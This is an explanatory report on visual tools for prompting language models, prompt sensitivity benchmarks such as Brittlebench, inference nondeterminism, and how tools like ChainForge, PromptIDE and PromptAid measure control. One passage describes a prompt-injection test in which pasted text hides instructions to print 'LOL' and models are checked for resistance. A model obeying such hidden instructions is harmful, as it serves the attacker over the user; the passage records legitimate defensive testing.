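# Visual tools for prompting language models and how much control they give

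## Prompts, examples and what it means to control a model

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces more text to follow it. The input text is called the prompt, and it contains everything the user supplies: instructions, worked examples, and the material for the model to handle. Since the early 2020s, researchers in human-computer interaction have built visual tools that let people compare wordings, pick examples, link prompts into sequences, or move a slider instead of rewriting a sentence. The builders usually say that these tools give users more control, which can mean several different things. Those meanings are easier to tell apart once it is clear how a model turns a prompt into text.

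### One task, two prompts

Take a small job: turning the name of a holiday into a calendar date. A programmer would once have needed a lookup table plus rules for every variant spelling, as Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *ScatterShot*, point out. With a language model, a user can simply state the job:

> Give the date of this holiday as month/day. Holiday: Independence Day (US). Date:

Or the user can show it, as in the prompt that *ScatterShot* gives:

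> Christmas => 12/25; Halloween => 10/31; Independence Day (US) =>

Researchers call a prompt with only an instruction "zero-shot" and a prompt with a few examples "few-shot". Each pair of an input and its output is called an in-context example, or demonstration. In in-context learning, the model picks up the pattern from the prompt alone, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Replacing "Independence Day (US)" with a blank turns the prompt into a prompt template, which software can fill with many different holidays.

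GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind *ScatterShot*, completes the second prompt with 7/04. Wu, Shen and colleagues add that the same approach handles "xmas", a misspelled St Patrick's Day (03/17) and the little-known Harriet Tubman Day (3/10). However, only one of the two March dates has a zero before the month. The two examples in the prompt don't show which format is right, because December and October both have two-digit numbers. They also don't show how to handle Easter, which moves every year. A user may not notice either gap until the model gives an odd answer. People tend to write examples for the patterns they think of first. This report later considers how much examples still help current models.

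### From prompt to text

A language model works in tokens, which are chunks of text: a common word may be a single token and a rare one several. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far. Software picks one token, adds it to the end, and the model computes again. For a prompt P, the probability of a whole output y₁…yₙ is therefore a product:

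p(y₁…yₙ | P) = p(y₁ | P) × p(y₂ | P, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | P, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

An early token thus affects everything after it.

The software can always take the most probable token, which is greedy selection, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. Temperature adjusts the draw. The model gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and at temperature T the probability of that token is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Suppose that only three tokens have any real chance of coming first after the holiday prompt. With invented numbers:

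| First token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| 07 | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| July | 2% | 10% | 19% |

A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a high one gives less likely tokens a better chance. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy selection, which always picks the most likely token. A related setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. At T = 1 and a threshold of 0.8, top-p would exclude "July". In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) set their tool's default temperature to 0.7 for brainstorming steps and 0 for classification. A practitioner's newsletter, *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want*, argues that when an output feels wrong, the cause is almost always the prompt rather than either setting.

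Some current models no longer offer these settings. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and top-p, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, which warns that setting a temperature has no effect and raises no error. OpenAI documents a different setting, reasoning effort, which guides how much a model thinks before it answers. It trades speed against quality and doesn't directly replace a randomness setting.

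### Why two runs of one prompt differ

Sampling accounts for much of the variation. With the 60, 30 and 10 percent split above, two independent runs of the same prompt begin with different tokens 54% of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which an open Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

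This happens because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition can change the total slightly. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the chip may add in a different order when the batch size changes with demand. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference is enough to change which one ranks first. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model.

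*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities also shift between runs. The shift is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is already uncertain. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may also replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone, which can change outputs over weeks or months.

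Repeated runs don't explore everything a model could produce. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six systems for six random numbers between 1 and 49, using four wordings and sending each 50 times. There are nearly 14 million possible tickets, but GPT-5.6 Luna returned only three different ones under the plainest wording, and one of those made up 96% of its answers. Grok 4.5 returned 36 different tickets under that wording but only 9 under one that mentioned a lottery, so wording can alter the spread of answers as well as their content. Żatuchin, who runs a company selling this kind of measurement, did not rule out that some providers were serving stored answers to repeated prompts, but the user sees limited variety in either case.

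### Three gulfs

The usual terms for describing what makes software hard to use come from the psychologist Donald Norman. In his model of interaction, a person sets a goal, forms an intention, specifies an action and carries it out, then perceives, interprets and evaluates what the system did. The gulf of execution is the gap between what people intend and the actions that would get the system to do it, and the gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system displays and people's understanding of it.

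Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, apply both to prompting. On the execution side, it is hard to specify degree in words, so users fall back on phrases like "more concise" and then "not that concise". One participant who wanted a text at 50% of its length got 20%. On the evaluation side, instructions pile up over a long conversation until users can't tell which one caused which change. Run-to-run variation makes this worse. Suppose a user adds an example to the holiday prompt and the answer changes from 7/04 to 07/04. The example may have caused the change, but with the invented probabilities above, rerunning the unchanged prompt would often have produced a different start too. Comparing one run before the edit with one after is therefore very weak evidence that the example had an effect.

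Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users can type any sentence instead of learning commands, but that forming an intention in the first place is still hard. Designers had mostly taken that earlier stage for granted. The designer of a word processor's bold button, for example, doesn't need to know why anyone wants bold. A language model given the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce a toast, but probably a generic one. To write a better prompt, the user has to think about the occasion, the length, the jokes and whether to mention golf.

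Subramonyam and colleagues use the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a user's first intention and a prompt that takes into account what the model can do with it. They find three gaps in it. The capability gap is not knowing what the task should be, given what the model can do. For example, someone who does not suspect that a model can read misspelled holiday names will correct them unnecessarily. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the output, which leaves the user no standard to judge it by. This resembles the gulf of evaluation, where users cannot read the system's feedback, but it has a different cause. Clearer displays can help with unreadable feedback but do little for someone who never decided what a good answer would be. Subramonyam and colleagues also warn that such users may fixate on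 the first draft they see and make only small changes to it.

They make a conceptual argument from cognitive science and an analysis of existing interfaces, and do not measure how large each gap is. Still, the disagreement matters in practice. A formality slider helps a writer who already knows that the letter is too stiff, but not one who hasn't thought about formality, unless the tool also suggests the slider. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that interfaces alone will not close the gulf of envisioning, and that models must also get better at understanding their users.

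### The families of tool

Comparison tools run many prompts, often on many inputs, and show the outputs side by side. Example-choosing tools such as *ScatterShot* search a user's data for cases that the current examples miss. Chain tools, such as the early *AI Chains*, split a task into a series of model calls, feed each call's output into the next, and let the user edit what passes between them. Scoring and optimising tools grade outputs automatically and may rewrite the prompt to raise the grade. Widget tools replace wording with sliders, switches and menus, which change either the prompt or the model's computation as it generates text. Attribution displays mark the parts of an output that a given part of the prompt is supposed to have influenced.

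### Four meanings of "more controllable"

*Measured control* is how closely outputs match a target fixed in advance, as scored by a person or model other than the user. Zhang and colleagues gave participants a finished text and asked them to reproduce it by prompting alone. One rater, who did not know which interface had been used, marked four preferences, such as audience and tone, as met or unmet, and a second rater reviewed the marks. Control with a slider can be measured without participants. Researchers generate text at every setting from 1 to 7, have a model judge (a language model that scores outputs) rate the trait on the same scale, and fit a line to the ratings. A slope of 1 means that one step on the slider moves the rated trait by one step.

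Wu, Terry and Cai asked two outsiders to choose the result that better met the task's goals, without telling them which interface had produced each one. This is a sound test of the finished work's quality, but it doesn't measure control separately, because a tool could do well by producing good text that depends little on the user's choices.

*Predictability* is how well a user can say beforehand what a change to the prompt or a widget will do. The direct test is to show people an edit, ask them to forecast the result, run the edit repeatedly and score the forecast against what happens. Neither study asked its participants for forecasts. Zhang and colleagues came closest by checking whether moving the slider makes the highlighted words more or less probable, as the highlighting indicates. They did not test whether people can use the highlights to predict results.

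*Transparency about causes* is whether the user learns correctly which part of the prompt produced which part of the output. Testing it requires removing or altering the supposed cause and checking whether the output changes as the display implies. Surveys measure transparency more loosely. *AI Chains* asks participants to rate whether the system is transparent about how it reaches its result, and adds "I could roughly track its progress", but a person can follow every step of a process and still misunderstand why it went wrong.

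*Perceived control* is how much control users say they had, usually on a seven-point scale. Wu, Terry and Cai worded their item as "I felt I had control creating with the system", followed by "I can steer the system towards the task goal". Users therefore gave one rating for both a feeling and a belief about what the system will do. Zhang and colleagues took five of their survey items from this earlier study, which makes the two sets of ratings easier to compare.

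A user can have almost any one of these without another. Someone who can retry easily can reach a target by trial and error without being able to predict any result, which is measured control without predictability. Someone can know from experience that a slider makes text funnier without knowing how. A display might correctly reveal that the model lacks a fact, which is useful to know but gives the user no control to adjust. In *AI Chains*, participants rated their control higher with chains than without, yet four of the twenty had questions about how changing an intermediate item would affect the final result.

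Perceived control is the easiest of the four to raise by accident. Even if a tool's temperature slider had no effect on the model, the text would often change after a user moved it, because output often varies between runs. Users could reasonably credit the slider. A study could detect this effect by giving some participants a slider that does nothing, as a placebo. Both studies instead compared their tool with a plain text interface, and participants could see which one they were using.

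Even where both kinds of control improve, the sizes of the improvements are hard to compare. Ratings use a seven-point scale, while a checklist of four yes-or-no items leaves little room for improvement once the ordinary interface gets nearly everything right. Zhang and colleagues wrote their target texts with the help of the plain chat interface and made sure that the texts could be produced with either interface. That was fair to the baseline, but it probably also limited the advantage they could measure for their own tool.

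## How much a model's answers change with wording and format

People who edit prompts make many changes they don't intend, such as swapping a dash for a colon, leaving a blank line or misspelling a word. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its meaning stays the same. If it is high, a user who improves an instruction and also happens to reformat it can't easily tell which change affected the answers.

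In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that varies features of a prompt such as separators, capital letters and spacing without changing its words. For example, "Holiday: Easter" might become "HOLIDAY - Easter". They found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, as Sadrieh (2026) recounts in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training models to be less sensitive to prompts. Typical gaps were smaller, and the models tested are now old. Large models of that period were also sensitive. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, the largest model of its family, were 45 points apart.

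### Brittlebench

The fullest recent test is *Brittlebench* (2026), by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, most of them at Meta. They took six established multiple-choice tests, covering school science, general knowledge, logic and graduate-level questions among other things, and altered the prompts in fifteen ways that fall into four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, dropped minor words, merged or split words, and stray spaces.
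- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation:** an added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** a rewrite by GPT-4o with new vocabulary, new syntax or no restriction.

To check that the changes had not altered the answers to the questions, the researchers used a model to judge 2,400 of the riskiest cases. It found five in which a change had destroyed something essential, for instance by breaking up "greater than". Three human experts marked a smaller set and agreed with the model 94% of the time.

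For each group Romanou and colleagues report the drop in accuracy from the most damaging change in it, averaged over the six tests. Here are five of their eight models, with drops in percentage points:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
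| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

The means in the last column are averages of worst cases. Averaging over all fifteen changes gives a loss of about 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 for GPT-5. The word-level changes are also harsher than they sound. At the default setting, each word has a one-in-two chance of getting a typo, which is far more than most people make. Ordinary paraphrase, which is closer to what a user of a prompting tool does, lowered most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5 is the exception, but there were only six tests, so the 95% interval for its drop is wide, from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

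Romanou and colleagues report that average performance fell by about 21% at worst. The smallest Llama model had a drop of that size, from 43.5% correct to 21.9%, when quotation marks enclosed the prompt. Some losses on programming problems were larger. Word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied broken words such as "numbe r" into its code, which then would not run.

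A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap, and several of these models score within three points of the one ranked next to them, so many of the reorderings are probably small. Quotation marks and line breaks affected the ranking most. Someone who tests each model with one prompt could therefore choose a different model after adding a few line breaks.

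The companies have since replaced both commercial models, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it probably performed below its best. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once. Two runs of an identical prompt can differ even at temperature 0, so some of the differences they attribute to the prompt may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Splitting the variance

A drop in average accuracy can hide a lot of movement. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measure how often individual questions change from right to wrong or back. They score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With Y for the score, D for the question and P for the version of the prompt, the total variance splits into two parts:

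Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part, item difficulty, is how much questions differ in their average score over all versions of the prompt. The second part, the prompt effect, is how much the score on a single question varies between versions, averaged over questions. Romanou and colleagues divide the prompt effect by the total to get what they call the brittleness score.

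Take four questions and two phrasings, each of which gets two questions right:

| Right under phrasing A | Right under phrasing B | Item difficulty | Prompt effect | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% |

Both phrasings score 50% in every row. In the top row, exactly one phrasing gets each question right, so every question averages 0.5 and all are equally hard. All the variance comes from the prompt. In the middle row, the phrasings agree on every question, so all the variance comes from the questions. A user who saw only the two accuracy figures could not tell these situations apart.

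The prompt effect made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. This share, the brittleness score, can be high even when few answers depend on phrasing. Suppose a model gets 99 questions out of 100 right under both phrasings and the last one right under only one. Its brittleness score is about 50%, because there is hardly any variance to divide up. The score reflects the kind of errors a model makes, so it has to be read alongside the number of errors. It also depends on which prompt changes are tested, and a harsher set would raise it for every model.

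### One phrasing is rarely best for every input

In the top row of the table, neither phrasing is better overall, but each is better for particular questions. This is called an interaction. In the thesis, Sadrieh measured how common interactions are, using four models from two families. The local span is the gap between the best and worst templates' scores on each input, averaged over all inputs. The global span is the gap between the best and worst templates' average scores. The interaction fraction is 1 minus the ratio of the global span to the local span.

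In the top row, the local span is 1 because the answer to every question switches between right and wrong depending on the phrasing. The global span is 0, so the interaction fraction is 100%. If phrasing A instead got questions 1 and 2 right and phrasing B got nothing right, both spans would be 0.5 and the fraction would be 0%. Phrasing A would then simply be the better choice.

Sadrieh attributes 54% of the variability on individual inputs to interaction between template and input, and more than 70% on some tasks, and finds that a single template is rarely best or worst for all inputs. The measure would count any noise in the answers as interaction, because random flips cancel out in averages and so raise the local span far more than the global one. Still, a template's average score is clearly a poor guide to how it will perform on a given input.

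In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Phi-4 a bookshelf problem about the combined thickness of four books. Phi-4 gave the correct answer, 188 mm, for the original wording, a polite version and a version addressed to an artist. When the researchers recast the problem as a series of questions ending with the same request, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information.

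In tests by Thakur and colleagues, Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wordings of 500 school maths problems. It got 99.2% right under at least one wording, but only 38.2% right under every wording. The last figure sounds worse than it is because each problem had many rewordings, about 20 on average across their tests. If each rewording carried an independent 4% risk of failure, a model would get only 44% of problems right under all 20. The eight models tested are also fairly small, with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points.

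Why prompts that mean the same thing should lead to different answers is not well understood. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial account. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and transforms that state layer by layer. For two prompts with states h₀ and h₁, the difference in the log probability of the correct next token is approximately bounded:

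|Δ log p| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the state. In a small Llama model, Liu and Chu found that the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Image classifiers tend to do the opposite, pulling pictures of the same thing together as they process them. A loose bound allows different answers but doesn't force them, so this is only a partial explanation. Liu and Chu also found that templates typically affected the model's raw output scores more than the questions did. All their models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

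### Current models on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout while keeping the same task. Each model answered every question six times.

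The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% on single answers to 73.7%, and the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 68.7% to 18.6%.

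Much of that fall is compounding, since small error rates add up over 16 answers. The pattern of errors is more relevant to wording, because it shows that models able to do a task can still fail on particular versions of it. For the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any error, all the errors were on one question and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Failure on one question was little help in predicting whether a model would fail the others in the same family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant.

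These results reflect more than prompt sensitivity. The variants change details as well as wording, and sometimes change the correct answer. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right only some of the time when given the same prompt. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict standard.

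Reasoning helped a lot on some of these tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 8.0% of families entirely right with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort. That suggests GPT-5 might have done better in *Brittlebench* with more reasoning. But when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, the average loss from word-level changes shrank only from 2.79 points to 2.38. More reasoning improves answers, but it seems to do less to stop them from changing with the prompt's wording and format.

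### How much of this is the scoring?

Some researchers think this sensitivity to wording is largely an artefact of scoring. An automatic scorer that expects "12" may mark "twelve" wrong, so rewording a prompt can seem to make a model less able when it only changes how the model expresses its answer. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) rewrote correct answers to a reading test in other valid forms, and the test's official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%.

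Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates. On a school science test, they first scored the open model Gemma 2 by the probability it gave to each listed option, a common method that doesn't use written replies. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge compared Gemma's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent between templates. The judge made little difference on a mathematics test whose scorer already recognised equivalent expressions. These results are strong evidence against taking old figures such as FormatSpread's 76 points as a measure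 of what models can do.

It is much weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. On the science test, Gemma was either right under every template or wrong under every template for 86% of the questions. For the other 14%, at least one template changed the outcome, although Gemma's average accuracy barely moved. The share of questions with consistent results was 73% over all six tests and 52% on the hardest one. Hua and colleagues read these figures as a sign of stability, but they also mean that for a user asking one question, there is about a one-in-four chance that some reasonable template would change whether the answer is right.

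The same caution applies to *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which reports that rewording 262 prompts produced no reliable shift in four models' behaviour. The models had to choose, for instance, whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. The result is based on how often they put the dog first overall, and that rate can stay steady while individual answers change in both directions.

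*Brittlebench* is itself open to the scoring objection, because its scorer reads only the letter that a model places between two answer markers. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below chance for questions with four or five options. Many of its replies presumably had no letter between the markers. The objection is weaker against the other two studies, by Thakur and colleagues and Kelly and colleagues, because both used model judges that accept equivalent answers. However, a judge's own prompt can also affect its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one small model gave the same verdict under two equivalent judging prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and another did so on 7 of 10.

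Whether a formatting error matters depends on who or what reads the output. A person who asks for the date of Independence Day will accept 7/4, 07/04 or "the fourth of July", but a program that expects two digits, a slash and two digits will accept only 07/04. For the program's owner, a test that scores format strictly is therefore more realistic.

### What a "best" prompt can promise

When a tool tests several prompts and recommends the one with the highest score, that score is an average for one set of inputs, one model and one scorer. It can also be too high. Suppose ten phrasings are equally good, each right 80% of the time, and the tool tries each one on the same 50 inputs. The total variance per answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If half of that comes from wording changing which inputs the model gets right, and those changes are independent across prompts and inputs, their contribution to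 the variance of the average is 0.08/50 = 0.0016, a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores will usually be about one and a half standard deviations above the true level. The recommended prompt will therefore score about 86% in the test but 80% on new inputs. Retesting it on inputs that weren't used to choose it would reveal the difference.

Even a phrasing that really is best on average will do worse than others on some inputs. Where that matters, a tool can try several phrasings on each input and take the most common answer, though this costs several times as much. It can also show the inputs on which the phrasings disagree, which are the ones most worth checking by hand. Replacing the model means testing the phrasings again, since one that worked well with the old model may not work well with the new one.

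How much the prompt matters also depends on which quality is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of outputs but only 4% of the variance in fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas. Repeated sampling from the same model explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in fluency. If a writer compared prompts by how many ideas each produced, the differences would therefore mostly be due to chance.

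Careful prompting can still help. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had a model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and scored the responses. Instructions with specific technical terms and exact directions tended to score well and vary little. They contrast "Check the inputs", which could refer to data types or to logic, with "Validate function parameters". Software that rewrote vague requests along these lines cut the variation in scores on programming tasks by 40.7%. Some of the variants added ambiguity or irrelevant background, so the study tested more than rewording, and scores near the top of a 100-point scale have less room to vary. But the advice is plausible, because specific instructions reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. Searching for a phrasing that happens to work is less promising. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026)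 sorted 50 judging prompts by six traits of wording, including length, syntax and the framing of the judge's role, and found that none of the six explained agreement between models better than a random grouping did.

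## Tools for comparing many prompts side by side

Someone who edits a prompt in a chat window usually sees one answer to one input and judges the edit by that. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes ten people, none of them AI specialists, who worked in much the same way. They had to improve a chatbot that plays a professional chef and talks a home cook through a recipe, and they could change only its prompt. The researchers had built a tool for this, BotDesigner, that supported systematic testing, but participants mostly used trial and error. They fixed whatever had gone wrong in the current conversation, and tended to take one good reply as proof that an instruction worked and one bad reply as proof that it didn't. They also expected the model to take instructions much as a person would, which often misled them.

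Testing two prompts on a single input gives very weak evidence about which is better. If prompt A handles 90% of inputs correctly and prompt B independently handles 60%, A alone succeeds in 36% of such tests and B alone in 6%. In the other 58%, both succeed or both fail, and the user learns nothing about which is better. The user will then probably keep the prompt they already have. Studies of prompting repeatedly find that users stay close to their first prompt and make only small edits to it, which is called fixation.

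### Templates, inputs, models and repeats

Comparison tools replace the single trial with a grid. The user writes two or more prompt templates, lists some inputs, and the software fills every template with every input. With the holiday task and invented outputs, a small grid might look like this:

| Template | Halloween | Harriet Tubman Day | Easter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the date as month/day. | 10/31 | 3/10 | 4/5 |
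| Give the date as two digits, a slash and two digits. If it changes every year, write "moves". | 10/31 | 03/10 | moves |

Someone who tested only Halloween would conclude that the longer instruction makes no difference.

ChainForge, a free tool released in 2023, extends the grid to several models and several runs of each prompt. Users draw boxes for templates, inputs, models and scoring, and connect them with lines. Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *ChainForge*, give the number of responses as roughly

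P prompts × M models × N responses per prompt × max(1, C chat histories)

where P already counts every combination of template and input. Two templates and five holidays make ten prompts. With two models and three responses each, that comes to 60 calls. Adding a third template brings the total to 90, but ChainForge stores earlier responses and sends only the 30 new calls. Storage saves money and time. It also means that a user may be comparing today's responses with responses from last week, when the provider may have been running a different version of the model.

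ChainForge keeps the columns of a table together instead of trying every combination of their values, so if a spreadsheet lists questions and their correct answers, each answer stays with its own question. The user can read the responses side by side, grouped by prompt or laid out as a table, or have the tool score them with a simple rule, a short program or a model judge (a later section covers judges). A plot then shows the scores by model or by template.

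Arawjo and colleagues give the example of a developer who is building a writing assistant and worries that users will paste in text with hidden instructions. She combines three commands (expand, shorten, rewrite) with four pieces of text containing instructions to print "LOL" instead. She sends the resulting 12 prompts to four models and collects three responses to each prompt from each model, for a total of 144. She then uses a one-line check to find the responses that start with "LOL". After fifteen minutes, GPT-4 looks the most resistant, with GPT-3.5 close behind, and her team picks GPT-3.5 because it is cheaper.

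The total of 144 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model faced only four attacks. Repeats are useful for measuring how much a model's answer to the same prompt varies between runs, but they don't show how it would respond to a fifth attack. A user with a fixed budget who wants to know how a prompt will do on new inputs should usually test more inputs instead of running more repeats.

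Programmers can run the same kind of grid in code. For example, promptfoo is a command-line tool that reads a file listing prompts and expected outputs. Visual tools mainly make these comparisons possible for people who would not write such a file, and they make the work faster for some people who would.

### PromptIDE: from twenty cases to a hundred

*Interactive and Visual Prompt Engineering for Ad-hoc Task Adaptation* (Strobelt, Webson and colleagues, 2022) describes PromptIDE, an earlier tool designed to speed up testing many prompts on many cases. It is meant for tasks with a set of possible answers, such as sorting news stories by topic, and needs some cases with known answers.

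In PromptIDE, the user writes a template with up to three slots and lists alternative wordings for each. Three slots with four wordings each make 64 prompts, and PromptIDE shows each as a card. It then runs all the prompts on up to 20 cases, one at a time, and re-sorts the cards after every case with the best scorers on top. The user can stop whenever a few prompts look promising, copy one to a second screen and edit it there, seeing results on a small batch after each edit. The last step is a test on 100 cases to check whether the user has fitted the prompt too closely to the few cases seen so far.

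The larger test also shows which answers the model confuses. In the news example, the model was often wrong on science and technology stories. A list of its highest-ranked words showed that it favoured "Science" over "Technology", the answer the user had offered. Changing that one word raised the score substantially. This is a good use of a comparison tool because the display pointed to a specific cause that the user could then test.

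The first stage is less reliable. On a task where the model had to decide whether one sentence implies another, scores on 20 cases ranged from 50% to 70% depending on the prompt. If the scores are independent, four prompts that are each right 60% of the time would typically differ by about that much by chance. Stopping when one prompt has pulled ahead makes the comparison even less reliable, because that prompt may only have had a lucky start. Strobelt and colleagues don't allow early stopping in the 100-case test because a small part of the data may not be typical of the rest.

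A prompt can also score well for reasons other than its instruction. On the same task, a prompt that asked whether the text was grammatically correct did better than one that asked whether the first sentence implied the second. When the researchers removed the question marks from the template, the irrelevant prompts consistently did worse, so the model may have been using the question mark as a cue. PromptIDE made this easy to find, at least for researchers who were looking for it. Strobelt et al. report comments from two colleagues but ran no user experiment.

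### PromptAid: suggesting what to try

A grid only helps if the user can think of several prompts to put in it. *PromptAid* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that suggests prompts in three ways.

- **Keywords.** The user clicks a word in the prompt. PromptAid turns it into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, finds the 20 nearest words in a vocabulary of 10,000, and offers the five closest and the five farthest of those. The mixture is deliberate, since close synonyms may change very little.
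- **Paraphrases.** A separate program rewrites the whole instruction, and PromptAid discards any rewrite that is too close to the original or to another rewrite, counted in single-character edits.
- **Worked examples.** For each test case, PromptAid looks for similar cases with known answers and adds between one and five of them to the prompt. It tries each number and keeps the one that scores best.

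The method for choosing examples is flawed because, when it adds more than one, it needs the correct answer to the test case, which a user with new data doesn't have. It picks exactly one example with that answer and takes the rest from other categories. This may also help the model guess the answer. With four news topics, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, but a model that copies the topic of one of two examples at random is right 50% of the time, because one of them always has the correct topic. This could explain some of the improvement in Mishra and colleagues' case study, where adding two examples raised the score of GPT-2, a small early model, from 50% to 80%.

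PromptAid also estimates the effect of each kind of rewording by sampling several changes and averaging their scores. In the same case study, a prompt started at 30%, and the panel showed an average of 10% after a keyword change and 20% after a paraphrase. The fictional user paraphrased anyway and got 50%. An average over many rewordings is a poor forecast for the one the user picks, so the panel offers little predictability, though some participants liked it as a guide to what to do next.

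In the user study, ten computer science graduate students tried to improve prompts with PromptAid and with a plain page that had one box for the prompt and another for test inputs. They rated PromptAid much higher for ease and for confidence in the finished prompt, and all ten preferred its visual aids. Mishra and colleagues report no scores for the prompts participants wrote with either interface, so these results only show how much control participants felt they had. The plain page also had no test set, and one participant said of it, "I didn't know how well my prompt was performing". The gain in confidence is therefore unsurprising, and it is unclear how much of it came from PromptAid's suggestions.

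This confidence may not be justified, because PromptAid scores every prompt on only 20 cases. In another of its case studies, changing a keyword raises a prompt's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and a paraphrase raises it to 80%, so each step is a gain of two cases. Even if only four cases changed, all from wrong to right, that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each change were equally likely to go either way.

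### The best of many is partly the luckiest

Trying more prompts makes this problem worse because luck inflates the highest score, as in the earlier example of ten equally good phrasings. If 20 prompts are each right 70% of the time and each is tested on 50 cases, the standard deviation of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true 70%, so the top prompt's score will be about 82%. It would be about 88% with 20 cases per prompt and about 76% with 200.

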